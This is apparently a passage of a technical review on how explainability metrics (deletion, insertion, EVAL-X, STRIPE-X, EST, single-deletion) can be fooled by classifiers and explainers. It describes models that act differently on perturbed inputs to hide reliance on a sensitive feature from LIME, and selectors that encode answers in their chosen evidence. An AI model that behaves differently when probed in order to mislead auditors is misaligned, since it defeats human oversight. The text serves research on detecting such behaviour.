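ID-ExpO has no case detector, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the network learned to act like one. But its insertion and deletion scores would look the same if it had.

Let f be an ordinary image classifier, and let g be one whose training improved its explanations. Suppose that they agree on the class of every complete photograph, and that a third classifier uses f for complete photographs and g for partly erased ones. Users see only f's predictions, but LIME works from partly erased copies, so it explains g. If deletion and insertion stop after half the pixels, they also use only partly erased images, and the third classifier gets exactly the same scores as g. Its explanation is faithful to g but may be quite wrong about f.

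Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the explanation and the model's confidence on altered inputs, so any two models that match on both get the same score, even if they behave differently on normal inputs. Hsia and colleagues describe an earlier system, by Slack and colleagues, that exploited the difference between altered and normal inputs to make LIME's explanations misleading. The system relied on a sensitive feature for its real decisions but concealed this by behaving differently on the altered inputs that LIME creates.

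A tester therefore needs evidence from outside the score. The table shows how much of it the two papers provide.

| Check | ID-ExpO | Classifier with a case detector |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions on complete inputs | accuracy similar or slightly lower | the same, apart from detector errors |
| Explanations of complete inputs | changed | the same |
| A metric not used in training | sensitivity-n rose | no such test |
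| An explainer not used in training | no such test | no such test; each explainer had its own detector |
| A different baseline value | no such test | no such test |

The changed explanations count in favour of ID-ExpO, at least with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM computes its heat map from the complete photograph, so a changed heat map means the network now processes complete photographs differently. LIME's heat maps are weaker evidence, because they could change even if only the network's response to erased patches had changed.

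But a network's heat maps can change without any change in how it makes decisions. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers whose probabilities match on every possible input. Adding the same set of numbers to every class's weights in the last layer shifts all the logits equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the differences between logits. An explainer that traces a logit back through the weights still produces very different heat maps for the two classifiers. On a test that tiles several photographs into a grid and measures how much of the attribution falls on the right one, one classifier scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%.

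Gairola and colleagues found that ordinary training choices have a similar effect. They froze the body of each network and retrained only the classification layer, using either the usual loss or one that treats each class as a separate yes/no question. The second loss consistently improved localisation and deletion results for many explainers, although it wasn't designed to improve explanations. Researchers comparing models therefore have to keep such details the same, or they may credit explainability training with gains that came from a change in the last layer.

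ID-ExpO's formulas use the same background value b in the loss and in the test, so testing with a different value would show whether a model has adapted to one kind of erasure. *Back to the Baseline* explains why the kind of erasure matters even for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its features. If erasing a feature sets it to zero, the output changes by the feature's weight times its value, so the best ranking of features uses both. If erasing adds random noise instead, the best ranking depends on the weights alone. A model trained with one kind of erasure could therefore learn to suit a ranking that does badly under the other.

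Deletion is probably the more informative score for this check. *Back to the Baseline* compared explainers under 11 baseline values and found that their insertion rankings hardly changed. About 80% of an insertion score came from images far outside the network's training distribution, so the top-ranked explainers were those that restored a recognisable picture soonest. A model could keep its advantage on insertion for the same reason, even if its explanations were no better.

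### Recent tests of explanation training

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel ran the most direct recent test in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026). They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted a shortcut in the training images, such as a coloured square in the corner that matched the type of clothing up to 95% of the time. An ordinary network learned to use the shortcut, and its accuracy fell when the squares became random. They could therefore measure what a network relied on without using its explanations.

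The study compared two ways of teaching a network to look at the clothing. One penalises heat maps that highlight anything else. The other changes the training images without using heat maps, for example by adding copies that show only the clothing. Penalising the heat maps increased the share of attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Changing the images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the heat maps less. The accuracy gains may be slightly overstated, because the study chose the strength of each method by accuracy on the same test.

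The study also tested explainers that were not used in training. The penalty used a simple gradient-based heat map, and the improvement carried over well to two other gradient-based explainers, but only weakly and inconsistently to LIME, SHAP and an explainer that covers up one part of the image at a time. If the network had really changed what it relied on, these explainers should have shown the change too. This suggests that much of the improvement was co-adaptation between the network and gradient-based explainers. Dembinsky and colleagues also invoke Goodhart's law. However, their images are artificial, and they trained with only one type of heat map.

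A medical study supports the same conclusion. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to classify brain tumours, with an extra loss that makes Grad-CAM give matching heat maps for an image and a flipped or cropped copy. The share of cases in which the heat map's brightest point fell inside the tumour rose from 27.24% to 36.02%. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third removal test stayed at 0.57. Greater model confidence alone could raise both insertion and deletion. The changes are also no larger than the variation between groups of patients, and the experiment used one dataset and one random seed, so it gives little reason to think that faithfulness changed.

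Jiao, Chen and colleagues report more favourable results in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026). They consider Grad-CAM too unfaithful to train on, so they replace it with a search that adds image regions one at a time until the network is confident enough. Training then encourages the network to use the matching regions, in the same order, when the photograph is flipped or rotated. On one vision network, the insertion score rose by 52.1% and the deletion score fell by 62.2%, while accuracy dropped by 0.28 percentage points.

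The insertion and deletion scores aren't independent evidence, because the search itself favours regions that give high confidence on their own and low confidence when removed. Accuracy on flipped and rotated photographs is a better check, because these photographs have no parts erased. In tests on two other networks, it rose by 0.55 and 0.33 points, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by at most 0.30 points. Explanation training improved normal behaviour here, but by far less than the insertion and deletion scores might suggest.

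Researchers have begun to include this kind of check in their experiments. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trains language models on one measure of faithfulness and reports how much they improve on other measures, which it calls "faithfulness gain transfer".

A gain that fails to carry over is a warning sign, but a drop in a faithfulness score doesn't show that training failed. In one experiment by Dembinsky and colleagues, combining both kinds of training made a network more accurate without the shortcut, less dependent on the coloured square, and better explained by human standards, but its score on a removal test fell. They think the heat maps' focus shifted to the clothing faster than the network's reliance did, so the maps no longer showed some of its remaining dependence on the square. An ordinary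 network can score well on the same test because its heat map highlights the square, which the network wrongly relies on.

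## Can an explanation pass on the answer instead of the reasons?

A network can learn to respond differently to the incomplete inputs that deletion and insertion use. Models in which a selector picks out evidence and a classifier then works from it, such as Lei and colleagues' beer-review model, seem to avoid this problem. Words that the selector leaves out can't have influenced the classifier. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call this guarantee "certification of exclusion" in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*.

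The guarantee covers only the classifier. The selector reads the whole input, so it can predict the answer itself and pass it to the classifier through the words it selects.

### How a selection becomes a signal

Hsia and colleagues give an example with two classes. The selector picks a full stop when a review is positive and a comma when it is negative. Almost every review contains both, so neither is evidence of the reviewer's opinion. But the classifier can learn that a full stop means "positive" and a comma means "negative", and it will be right whenever the selector is.

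Joint training can favour a selector that encodes the answer in what it selects. Suppose the loss is the share of wrong predictions plus 0.01 for each selected word. A selector that picks the four most informative words leaves out some context, so the classifier gets 10% of reviews wrong and the loss is 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14. A selector that uses punctuation as a code needs only one word. If it classifies 95% of reviews correctly from the full text, the loss is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. The penalty meant to keep explanations short increases the code's advantage.

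No one has to design the code. Early in training, the selector may happen to pick full stops slightly more often in positive reviews. The classifier learns to lean towards "positive" when it sees one, and this rewards the selector for picking full stops in positive reviews even more often. Liu and colleagues point out that a pattern can be unrelated to the label in the data and still become related to it through selection:

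P(positive | the review contains a full stop) = P(positive), but

P(positive | the selector picked the full stop) > P(positive).

They show a real case, which they admit they cherry-picked, in which a model of Lei and colleagues' type correctly judged a beer's appearance as positive and gave a single full stop as its explanation. They also trained a selector to pick about 10% of each review, without rewarding it for helping the classifier. A classifier trained on these arbitrary selections still reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same selections, so the selections contained little real evidence. But the first classifier did much worse on new reviews, so some of its 95% accuracy was probably due to ordinary memorisation.

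Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the best solution under joint training can select at most one feature, whose position tells the classifier which class to predict. This happens when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with each selected feature. They also trained L2X, a jointly trained model, to classify handwritten digits from a single pixel. It was right 96.0% of the time, although nobody could recognise a digit from one pixel.

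A selector can also hide just part of the reasoning. In Jethani and colleagues' medical example, the task is to predict whether a patient with chest pain will die. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines which scan is useful. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan matters, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may matter more. If the selector passes only the relevant scan to the classifier, the classifier can infer the troponin result from which scan it received, so the explanation can leave out troponin.

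These explanations do well on a simple sufficiency test. If a tester passes the selected words straight to the classifier, the classifier's confidence doesn't change, because those words were already its only input. The score is exactly 0, which is better than any explainer achieved on Hsia and colleagues' ordinary film-review classifier. A model that selects its own evidence would get this score even if it selected only punctuation.

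### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a general definition of encoding in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation consists of a choice of features and their values. It is encoding if the choice provides information about the label that the values don't.

Let v be a set of features, x_v their values in the input x, and y the label. Let E_v equal 1 if the explainer picks exactly the set v for this input, and 0 otherwise. The explanation is encoding if, for some explanations (v, a) that occur with a probability above zero, y and E_v are dependent given x_v = a. Since E_v has only two values, this means that

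P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a).

If the classes in the punctuation example are equally common, a reader who knows only that a review contains a full stop should give "positive" a probability of 0.5, but one who also knows that the selector picked the full stop can be nearly certain of the class.

Encoding explanations may also look sensible. Puli and colleagues describe a review that says the reviewer's day was terrible and the film was not great. The explainer uses "not great" to classify the review as negative, then highlights "terrible" because that word is a stronger sign of a negative review. "Terrible" describes the day, but most readers would accept it as a reason.

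The definition works for explanations of data and of models, since y can be either the true label or the model's prediction. An explanation that doesn't encode can still be bad. For example, an explainer that always highlights the first word never encodes, because its choice is the same for every input. Not encoding guarantees only that the explanation doesn't depend on hidden evidence about the label, a property that Puli and colleagues call "what you see is what you get".

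### An evaluator trained separately

Jethani and colleagues' test for encoding, EVAL-X, replaces the classifier with an independent evaluator. They train the evaluator to predict the label from inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden. Because the hiding is random, the pattern of missing features contains no information about the label, so the evaluator has to learn from the visible values. The tester then gives it only the features that the explainer selected and measures its accuracy. ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, lacks this protection because its new network can learn to predict the label from the pattern of the explainer's masks.

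EVAL-X exposed the single-pixel explanations. Accuracy on the digits fell from 96.0% with L2X's own classifier to 11.4% with EVAL-X, close to guessing among ten digits. For INVASE, another jointly trained model, it fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. Jethani and colleagues also built REAL-X, which trains its classifier on random masks, as EVAL-X does, and uses that classifier to train the selector. The classifier therefore never learns from the selector's choices. REAL-X's accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

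Hsia and colleagues then found two ways to encode the prediction without being caught. Both use only the model's prediction and no other information about the model. The first highlights the words in a review that are most typical of the predicted class in the training data. The model was right on 92.5% of film reviews, and Hsia and colleagues counted an explanation as caught if EVAL-X's accuracy was more than 10% lower than the model's. EVAL-X's accuracy was 61.5% with one highlighted word and 77.6% with five, so both were caught. With ten words it was 83.7% and with 100 it was 92.4%, so both passed.

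The second method tries words from the review on the evaluator until one makes it predict the desired label, and highlights that word. The evaluator's accuracy then matches the model's exactly. Hsia and colleagues also tested a version without access to the evaluator, which used the majority vote of four copies they had trained. In that version, explanations of 50 words or more passed.

Ten strongly positive words are evidence that a review is positive, but the explainer would have highlighted the same words for any model that made the same prediction. EVAL-X measures whether the highlighted words support the label, so a high score doesn't show that the model used them.

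Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score can't be encoding, a property they call weak detection. The proof assumes that the evaluator's probabilities are exact and that the explainer can select any number of features. It also uses a score based on the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gives the true label, whereas Hsia and colleagues used accuracy. In practice, explanations have to be short, and the highest score may be unattainable. A tester then needs strong detection, where every non-encoding explanation scores above every encoding one, and EVAL-X doesn't provide this.

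The counterexample has three features, a, b and c, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c is 1, the label equals a 90% of the time. If c is 0, it equals b 90% of the time. An explainer that hides c and shows only whichever of a and b matters is encoding. Given only that a = 1, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.7. If the reader also knows that the explainer shows a only when c is 1, the probability rises to 0.9.

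To catch such cases, Puli and colleagues measure the extra information directly. For each explanation, they calculate the mutual information between E_v and y given the displayed values, which is how much the explainer's choice reduces the uncertainty about the label. This is zero only if the explanation doesn't encode. They subtract it from the EVAL-X score to get a new score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · (average information in the choice).

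With α = 20, the value they used in their experiments, the scores in the three-feature example are:

| What the explanation shows | EVAL-X | Information in the choice | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b matters | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| Whichever of a and b matters, without c | −0.441 | 0.102 | −2.476 |
| Always a | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
| Always c | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |

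EVAL-X ranks the complete explanation first, as the proof guarantees. But if the explainer can show only one feature, EVAL-X ranks the encoding explanation above the two non-encoding ones. STRIPE-X ranks the encoding explanation last. Guessing without any features would score −0.693 here, and a non-encoding explanation can't score lower, so a STRIPE-X score below −0.693 is a sign of encoding. ROAR gives the encoding explanation its best possible score, because removing the one feature that matters leaves nothing that predicts the label.

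Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X encodes too when its explanations must be very short. When limited to one feature in simulated data, it left out the deciding feature in the same way on at least 80% of inputs. When limited to one of four patches in composite pictures of cats and dogs, it did so on every picture. They also tested Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on short reviews that gave one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives. The researchers asked Llama 3 for the sentiment and told it to select every word it had relied on. In over 70% of cases, it selected the correct adjective but left out the sentence that showed which adjective was correct. Llama 3's STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

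STRIPE-X is harder to use on real data, where nobody knows the true probabilities. The tester has to estimate the probability of the label given each set of visible features, and the probability that the explainer would choose that set. If the estimates are poor, a large α can give a non-encoding explanation a bad score, and a small α can let an encoding explanation pass. The experiments used simulated data, composite pictures and reviews written from templates, so they don't show how reliable the estimates would be for ordinary photographs or documents.

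### Graph networks with irrelevant explanations

The strongest recent evidence comes from graph neural networks, whose input is a graph of nodes and links. In a self-explaining graph network, an extractor e selects part of the input graph G as the explanation, R = e(G), and a classifier g makes the prediction, g(R), from that part.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) prove in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* that such a network can be perfect by the standard of its own training while its explanations are irrelevant. They assume that every graph contains one particular node for each class. Since these nodes are always present, they can't help to tell the classes apart. Let z_y be the node for class y, and let φ(G) be the correct class of G. Then the network with

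e(G) = z_φ(G) and g(z_y) = y

reaches the optimal true risk, meaning the lowest possible value of the training loss averaged over all the data. The extractor finds the correct class and selects the matching node, and the classifier reads off the class. The prediction is always right, and the explanation is as small as it can be without being empty, so neither the error term nor the penalty on the explanation can fall any further.

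The theorem covers five published designs: GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. It assumes that the graph fully determines the label and that the extractor gives each node either full relevance or the lowest relevance the design allows. It doesn't show that training will find this solution, and it doesn't rule out an honest solution that is equally good.

Azzolin and colleagues illustrate this problem with graphs of red and blue nodes, where the task is to identify the more common colour. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which have no links. The extractor selects the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and the violet node otherwise. The classifier answers "red" when it receives the green node and "blue" when it receives the violet one. The network is always right, but a user would see only a green or a violet node and learn nothing about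 the counting. Swapping green and violet in both the extractor and the classifier gives another network that is always right but selects the other node as the explanation for every graph.

The nodes don't have to appear in every graph, because the extractor can assign several irrelevant nodes to each class when different graphs contain different ones. If no single node works, it can use larger irrelevant parts of the graph.

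### Known-unfaithful explanations as a test

Developers can also deliberately train a network to give irrelevant explanations. Azzolin and colleagues used such networks to test faithfulness metrics, which researchers usually validate against human annotations or explanations that they gradually randomise. Azzolin and colleagues knew that these networks' explanations were unfaithful, so a good metric should reject them.

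The benchmark used three kinds of network and four datasets: the coloured graphs, handwritten digits turned into graphs of image patches, the MUTAG molecules, and sentences from film reviews. Each sentence had an added comma and full stop that were not linked to the words, and the networks used this punctuation as their code, much as in Hsia and colleagues' example. Each metric allowed up to 50 changes to each graph. An explanation fails a sufficiency metric if changing the rest of the graph changes the predicted class. For necessity metrics, it fails if removing it leaves the prediction unchanged.

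The results for GSAT show how much the metrics differ:

| Share of unfaithful explanations rejected (GSAT) | Coloured graphs | Digits | MUTAG | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid−: remove everything except the explanation | 12% | 65% | 21% | 51% |
| Fid+: remove the explanation | 15% | 38% | 5% | 19% |
| Suf: swap the rest with part of another graph | 3% | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| RFid−: remove random links outside the explanation | 11% | 99% | 70% | 14% |
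| EST | 49% | 100% | 94% | 62% |

On MUTAG, Fid+ rejected only 5% of the explanations. They looked necessary because removing them nearly always changed the prediction. But the classifier depends on the node that carries the code, so removing that node can change the prediction even though the node has nothing to do with the chemistry.

EST, the extension sufficiency test, is Azzolin and colleagues' own metric. It keeps the explanation, adds back various parts of the rest of the graph, and looks for the largest change in the prediction:

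EST(R, G) = the maximum, over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G, of d(g(e(G)), g(e(G′))),

where d measures the difference between two predictions. If the explanation really contains everything the network needs, adding other parts of the same graph shouldn't matter.

In the coloured example, the extractor selects the green node when a graph has more red nodes than blue. Fid− then removes everything except the green node. The red and blue counts are now equal, both zero, so the extractor selects green again and the prediction doesn't change. Removing links has no effect either, because the network only counts nodes. EST can also test the green node with just a few blue ones, which changes the answer.

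EST rejected at least 48% of explanations in every combination of network and dataset, while each of the other metrics in the table fell to 12% or below in at least one. EST wasn't always the best, though. On MUTAG, for example, Suf rejected slightly more. In a test that allowed more attempts, EST's rejection rate rose to about 65%, while the other metrics either didn't improve or levelled off at around 17%.

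A metric that rejected everything would have scored perfectly on this benchmark, so false alarms matter too. Azzolin and colleagues report that EST accepted explanations that contained all the relevant information, while Suf and another metric wrongly rejected them. But they acknowledge that EST can reject a faithful explanation just because a partial graph is out of distribution, a risk they accept because they consider missing an unfaithful explanation worse. Models that handle partial inputs differently are therefore hard to compare using EST, as they are using deletion scores.

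EST also doesn't penalise explanations that include too much. If the explanation is the whole graph, there is nothing left to add, so the score is perfect.

### Irrelevant explanations without intent

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the same kinds of network with their normal losses and no target explanations. They did choose settings that favour small explanations. For DIR, a design that keeps a fixed share of each graph, they cut the share from 50% to 1% on the coloured graphs and from 60% to 10% on the film reviews. The results were mixed:

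| Data | Network | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | What the explanations highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured graphs | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | green and violet nodes |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | background pixels |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | the digit |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | single atoms |
| Film reviews | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | punctuation and common function words |
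| Film reviews | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | emotional words |
| Film reviews | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | the whole sentence |

Ordinary training can therefore produce irrelevant explanations, but it doesn't always. SMGNN highlighted the background in the digit images but highlighted the emotional words in the reviews, so its design alone doesn't determine whether its explanations are relevant. GSAT's perfect result on the reviews reflects the limitation of EST just mentioned.

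The descriptions in the last column are based on examples the researchers inspected. The settings also favoured small explanations more strongly than some of the original designs did, but other developers may well choose similar settings because people usually want short explanations. They wouldn't notice the problem from accuracy alone, since DIR's accuracy fell by only about two percentage points on the coloured graphs and the reviews when its explanations became so small.

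### Do better designs prevent encoding?

Many developers have tried to prevent encoding by changing how they train their models. One approach is to remove the signal that a fixed mask provides, since a classifier can easily detect which features are missing if hidden ones always become zero. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) partly replaces each feature with a random value drawn from the data, so that hidden features look like normal ones. The paper tests whether the model finds a switch feature, one that determines which other features matter, as troponin does in the medical example. In its simulations, the switch is above or below zero equally often, so a jointly trained model can hide it half of the time, using a zero to stand for one of the two cases.

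The results came close to that prediction. INVASE marked the switch as important in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, while Hide&Seek did so in 100%. Hide&Seek's rate stayed above 99.4% even when the features were strongly correlated. This is good evidence that fixed masks cause some of the encoding and that random replacement can prevent it.

However, the mathematical guarantee applies to an idealised version, which keeps or replaces each feature whole and draws the replacements to fit the features it keeps. The real model blends features and draws each replacement independently. Its classifier could in principle learn to detect combinations of values that don't belong together, although Ellinson and colleagues found no sign of this. REAL-X also found the switch in 100% of cases in their tests, but Puli and colleagues found that its explanations hid a switch when it could select only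 one feature. A model that passes a test when it can select as many features as it needs may still encode under a tight limit.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) takes a related approach with a network that learns to predict and to select features together. The same prediction layer processes both the full input and a version that keeps only the selected features, and the network is trained to make the two predictions agree. The remaining features can be given fixed values, random values, or values chosen by an attack to make agreement as difficult as possible. The attack is the most demanding option because the selected features must support the prediction even under the worst changes the attack finds. With fixed values, the network could still learn to recognise which features were masked.

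Another approach adds a penalty or a second training goal. Liu and colleagues note that earlier methods of this kind, which give the model extra information about the full text, can still fail. They add an attacker that selects words from a review to make the classifier give the wrong answer. If the classifier has learnt that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. They then train the classifier to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative. The attacks succeeded very often without this training and about half the time with it, which is close to chance for two classes.

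The explanations also agreed better with human annotations. On one beer dataset, the F1 score for the overlap rose from 48.8 to 57.8. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, though the text experiments used only one random seed. The attacks are more relevant to whether explanations encode the answer, but an attacker may also succeed by selecting real evidence for the other side, since some reviews contain both praise and criticism.

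Stronger penalties on explanation length can make explanations less stable and predictions less accurate. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) rerun self-explaining graph networks on their own explanations, and the networks often select different links the second time. Under a moderate penalty, this mainly affects links that don't matter for the task. When the researchers made the penalty very strong for SMGNN on an artificial dataset, the scores of the important links also became unstable, and accuracy fell from around 95–97% to 81%.

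Tai and colleagues use the second run to correct the explanations by lowering each link's score in proportion to how much it changed. This needs no retraining and adds only about 4–6% to the computation. But the correction removes unstable links, so it can miss a code for the answer that is stable. In the coloured example, a network that selects the green node will select it again when given only that node, so this check wouldn't flag the explanation.

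Better metrics can catch more cases, but each covers only part of the problem. STRIPE-X checks whether the choice of features carries extra information about the label, while EST checks whether the rest of the input can change the prediction. An explainer that always highlights the first word passes STRIPE-X but will usually fail EST. One that highlights the whole input passes both, so testers also have to compare models at the same explanation length. Designs that explain through named concepts need separate checks because the concept values can carry hidden information about the answer, a problem called concept leakage.

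## Which tests allow one model to be compared with another?

Deletion and insertion scores depend on a model's confidence, the number of features it relies on and its robustness to damaged inputs. Explainability training can alter all three, so a fair comparison needs a different kind of test. Hesse and colleagues designed one such test, the in-domain single-deletion score, for image classifiers. Other researchers build tasks in which they know the right explanation in advance, or check whether the metrics distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

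### Deleting one patch at a time

Before the test, each network gets the extra training described earlier, in which half of the ImageNet photographs have one of their 16 equal patches, chosen at random, filled with a single colour. The tester then takes a new photograph, removes each patch in turn, putting it back before removing the next, and records how far the logit for the photograph's class falls. These 16 drops serve as the true importance of the patches. The tester also adds up the explanation's attributions inside each patch. The score is

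the average, over all photographs, of r(a1, …, a16; d1, …, d16),

where a_m is the total attribution in patch m, d_m = f(x) − f(x without patch m), and r is the rank correlation. It is 1 if the two lists are in the same order, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The extra training includes photographs with one missing patch as often as the test does, so they are not a new kind of input for the network. The missing patch is chosen at random, so its position carries no information about the class. This avoids the leakage that affects ROAR.

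The score depends only on the order of the drops, so rescaling a network's confidence doesn't change it. In the earlier example, four features add 2, 1, 1 and 0 to the logit, and removing any one of them lowers the logit by the amount it added. Multiplying the logit by 3 makes the drops 6, 3, 3 and 0, which are in the same order. On all three versions of that model, a correct explanation therefore scores 1, and one that swaps the values of the first two features scores 0.5. The two linear models of Edin and colleagues, which had comprehensiveness scores of 0.75 and 0.90, also both score 1.

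The drawback of using ranks is that a trivial drop counts as much as a large one. Suppose a network relies almost entirely on one of 16 patches, and an explanation ranks that patch first but puts the other 15 in random order. The explanation's expected score is only about 0.18, even though the order of those 15 hardly matters. Ranking the second patch correctly as well would raise the expected score to about 0.33. A network trained to rely on very few pixels could therefore score badly even if its explanations were good.

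The choice of baseline value matters much less here than for ordinary deletion. When Hesse and colleagues replaced the single colour with random noise or a blurred image in both training and testing, the new rankings of explainers correlated with the original at 0.99 and 0.96, respectively. Using 4 or 64 patches also gave similar rankings, although with 64 most explainers scored between 0 and 0.06, too low to tell them apart. Fine-tuning with different random seeds hardly changed the ranking either, but that check used only ResNet-50, so it doesn't show how stable the differences between architectures are.

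### Results on ImageNet

Hesse and colleagues compared 23 explanation methods. The best general-purpose explainer on a ResNet-50 was a version of integrated gradients that starts from random noise instead of a blank image. Two networks designed to be explainable did better, each with its own built-in explanation:

| Network | Explanation | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Single-deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
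| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients from noise | 76.9% | 0.255 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 76.9% | 0.236 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | built in | 75.8% | 0.314 |
| BagNet-33 | built in | 68.4% | 0.797 |

Some other tests couldn't have made this comparison. For example, one test checks whether the attributions add up to the change in the model's output, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that any method designed to make them add up passes automatically.

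The two explainable networks work quite differently. *B-cos Networks* (2022) replaces the usual weighted sum w · x in each unit of the network. As *B-cos LM* (2025) writes it, the unit computes

|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (ŵ · x),

where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and cos(x, w) measures how closely the input lines up with it. With B = 2, an input with a cosine of 0.9 keeps 90% of its ordinary response, and one with a cosine of 0.3 keeps 30%. For any one photograph these factors are fixed numbers, which is why the network reduces to the linear map that serves as its explanation. But the map depends on the photograph. Deleting a patch changes the map for the remaining patches too, so contributions in the intact photograph don't have to match the effects of deletion.

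*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes BagNet-33, a ResNet-50 modified so that it processes a photograph only through windows 33 pixels wide. The network calculates the evidence for each class in each window separately, then averages it across windows. A map of the evidence from each window is the explanation. The network does not use the arrangement of the windows, so a picture of five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

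Among ordinary networks, the scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and most explainers also scored lower on a wider ResNet-50. Removing the layers that normalise activations raised the scores, and removing the constants that each layer adds raised nearly all of them further. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores. BagNet-33 is about 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ResNet-50, while the B-cos network is only about one point less accurate.

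### Does the test favour BagNet?

BagNet's design makes the effect of deleting a patch unusually easy to predict. On a standard photograph 224 pixels wide, each of the 16 patches is 56 pixels wide. Blanking one changes the evidence only in windows that overlap it. The logit therefore falls by roughly the evidence the explanation shows in that patch, minus the evidence a blank patch provides, which is about the same wherever the patch is. Windows that cross the edge of a patch are probably one reason the score is 0.797 rather than 1.

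Brendel and Bethge show that if several changes to an image are more than a window's width apart, their joint effect on BagNet's logit equals the sum of their separate effects. In a 4 × 4 grid, the patches in 78 of the 120 possible pairs don't touch, so they are at least 56 pixels apart. Deleting both patches in any of these pairs lowers the logit by exactly the sum of the two separate drops.

In networks other than BagNet, patches can interact. Suppose a network needs only one wheel to recognise a bicycle. Deleting either wheel alone has no effect, so single deletion gives each an importance of zero, but deleting both might lower the logit by 3. A heat map that highlights both wheels would describe this network helpfully but score poorly. The same heat map would score well for BagNet, which responds to each wheel separately.

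Brendel and Bethge measured such interactions in ordinary networks. They covered every second patch in every second row with its average colour, first one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. VGG-16, an older image network, showed few interactions between patches more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more. Single-deletion scores were higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and higher on shallow ResNets than on deep ones. Deep networks may therefore score lower partly because the 16 separate drops leave out more of the interactions between patches, even if the explanations are no worse.

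Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they don't test combinations of patches. They argue that every explanation has to simplify the model and that no single level of simplification is correct. This is a reasonable defence when comparing explainers on one network, because the same simplification applies to all of them. It is weaker when comparing networks, because treating patches separately suits BagNet very well but may suit a deep ResNet badly.

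Deleting pairs of patches would help to settle this. The tester could predict each pair's drop from the sum of the attributions in the two patches, and again from the sum of the two measured single-patch drops. The second prediction doesn't use an explainer, so its accuracy would show roughly how well any patch-by-patch description can fit the network. If that accuracy were poor for ResNet-50, some of BagNet's lead would come from its lack of interactions between patches. If it were good, the low scores on ResNet-50 would mostly be due to the explainers. The extra training would also have to include photographs with two missing patches.

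BagNet's lack of interactions helps people who use heat maps, because a heat map can only show separate contributions. But the score of 0.797 doesn't mean BagNet's explanations are three times as good as ResNet-50's for every purpose.

Brendel and Bethge also used BagNet's heat maps to choose which patches to hide from other networks. Hiding these patches lowered the other networks' confidence more than hiding the patches chosen by several popular explainers, even though those explainers had full access to the networks. Brendel and Bethge conclude that the networks rely on similar parts of the image. The result also implies that an explanation can do well on a deletion test without containing any information about the network being tested.

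### Does masked fine-tuning make the comparison fair?

The extra training removes an unfair difference between networks, but it also changes them. After fine-tuning, ResNet-50's confidence in the correct class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, more than a third of the 0.133 difference between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Its Grad-CAM heat maps changed by 0.047, about a quarter of the 0.193 difference between the two architectures. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned networks still use very similar features, but they report these checks only for ResNet-50 and VGG-16, not for the two explainable networks.

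The check is probably most important for BagNet. After fine-tuning, its accuracy on intact photographs rose by 4.16 percentage points, from 64.21% to 68.37%, while no other network's changed by more than 1.31 points. The fine-tuned BagNet's explanation score may therefore not apply to the original.

Fine-tuning also changed which explainer came first on ResNet-50. Without it, Grad-CAM scored 0.342 and integrated gradients from noise scored 0.261. With it, Grad-CAM fell to 0.236 and integrated gradients stayed almost the same at 0.255. These scores don't show whether unfamiliar images unfairly helped Grad-CAM in the test without fine-tuning, or whether fine-tuning changed the network in a way that suits Grad-CAM less.

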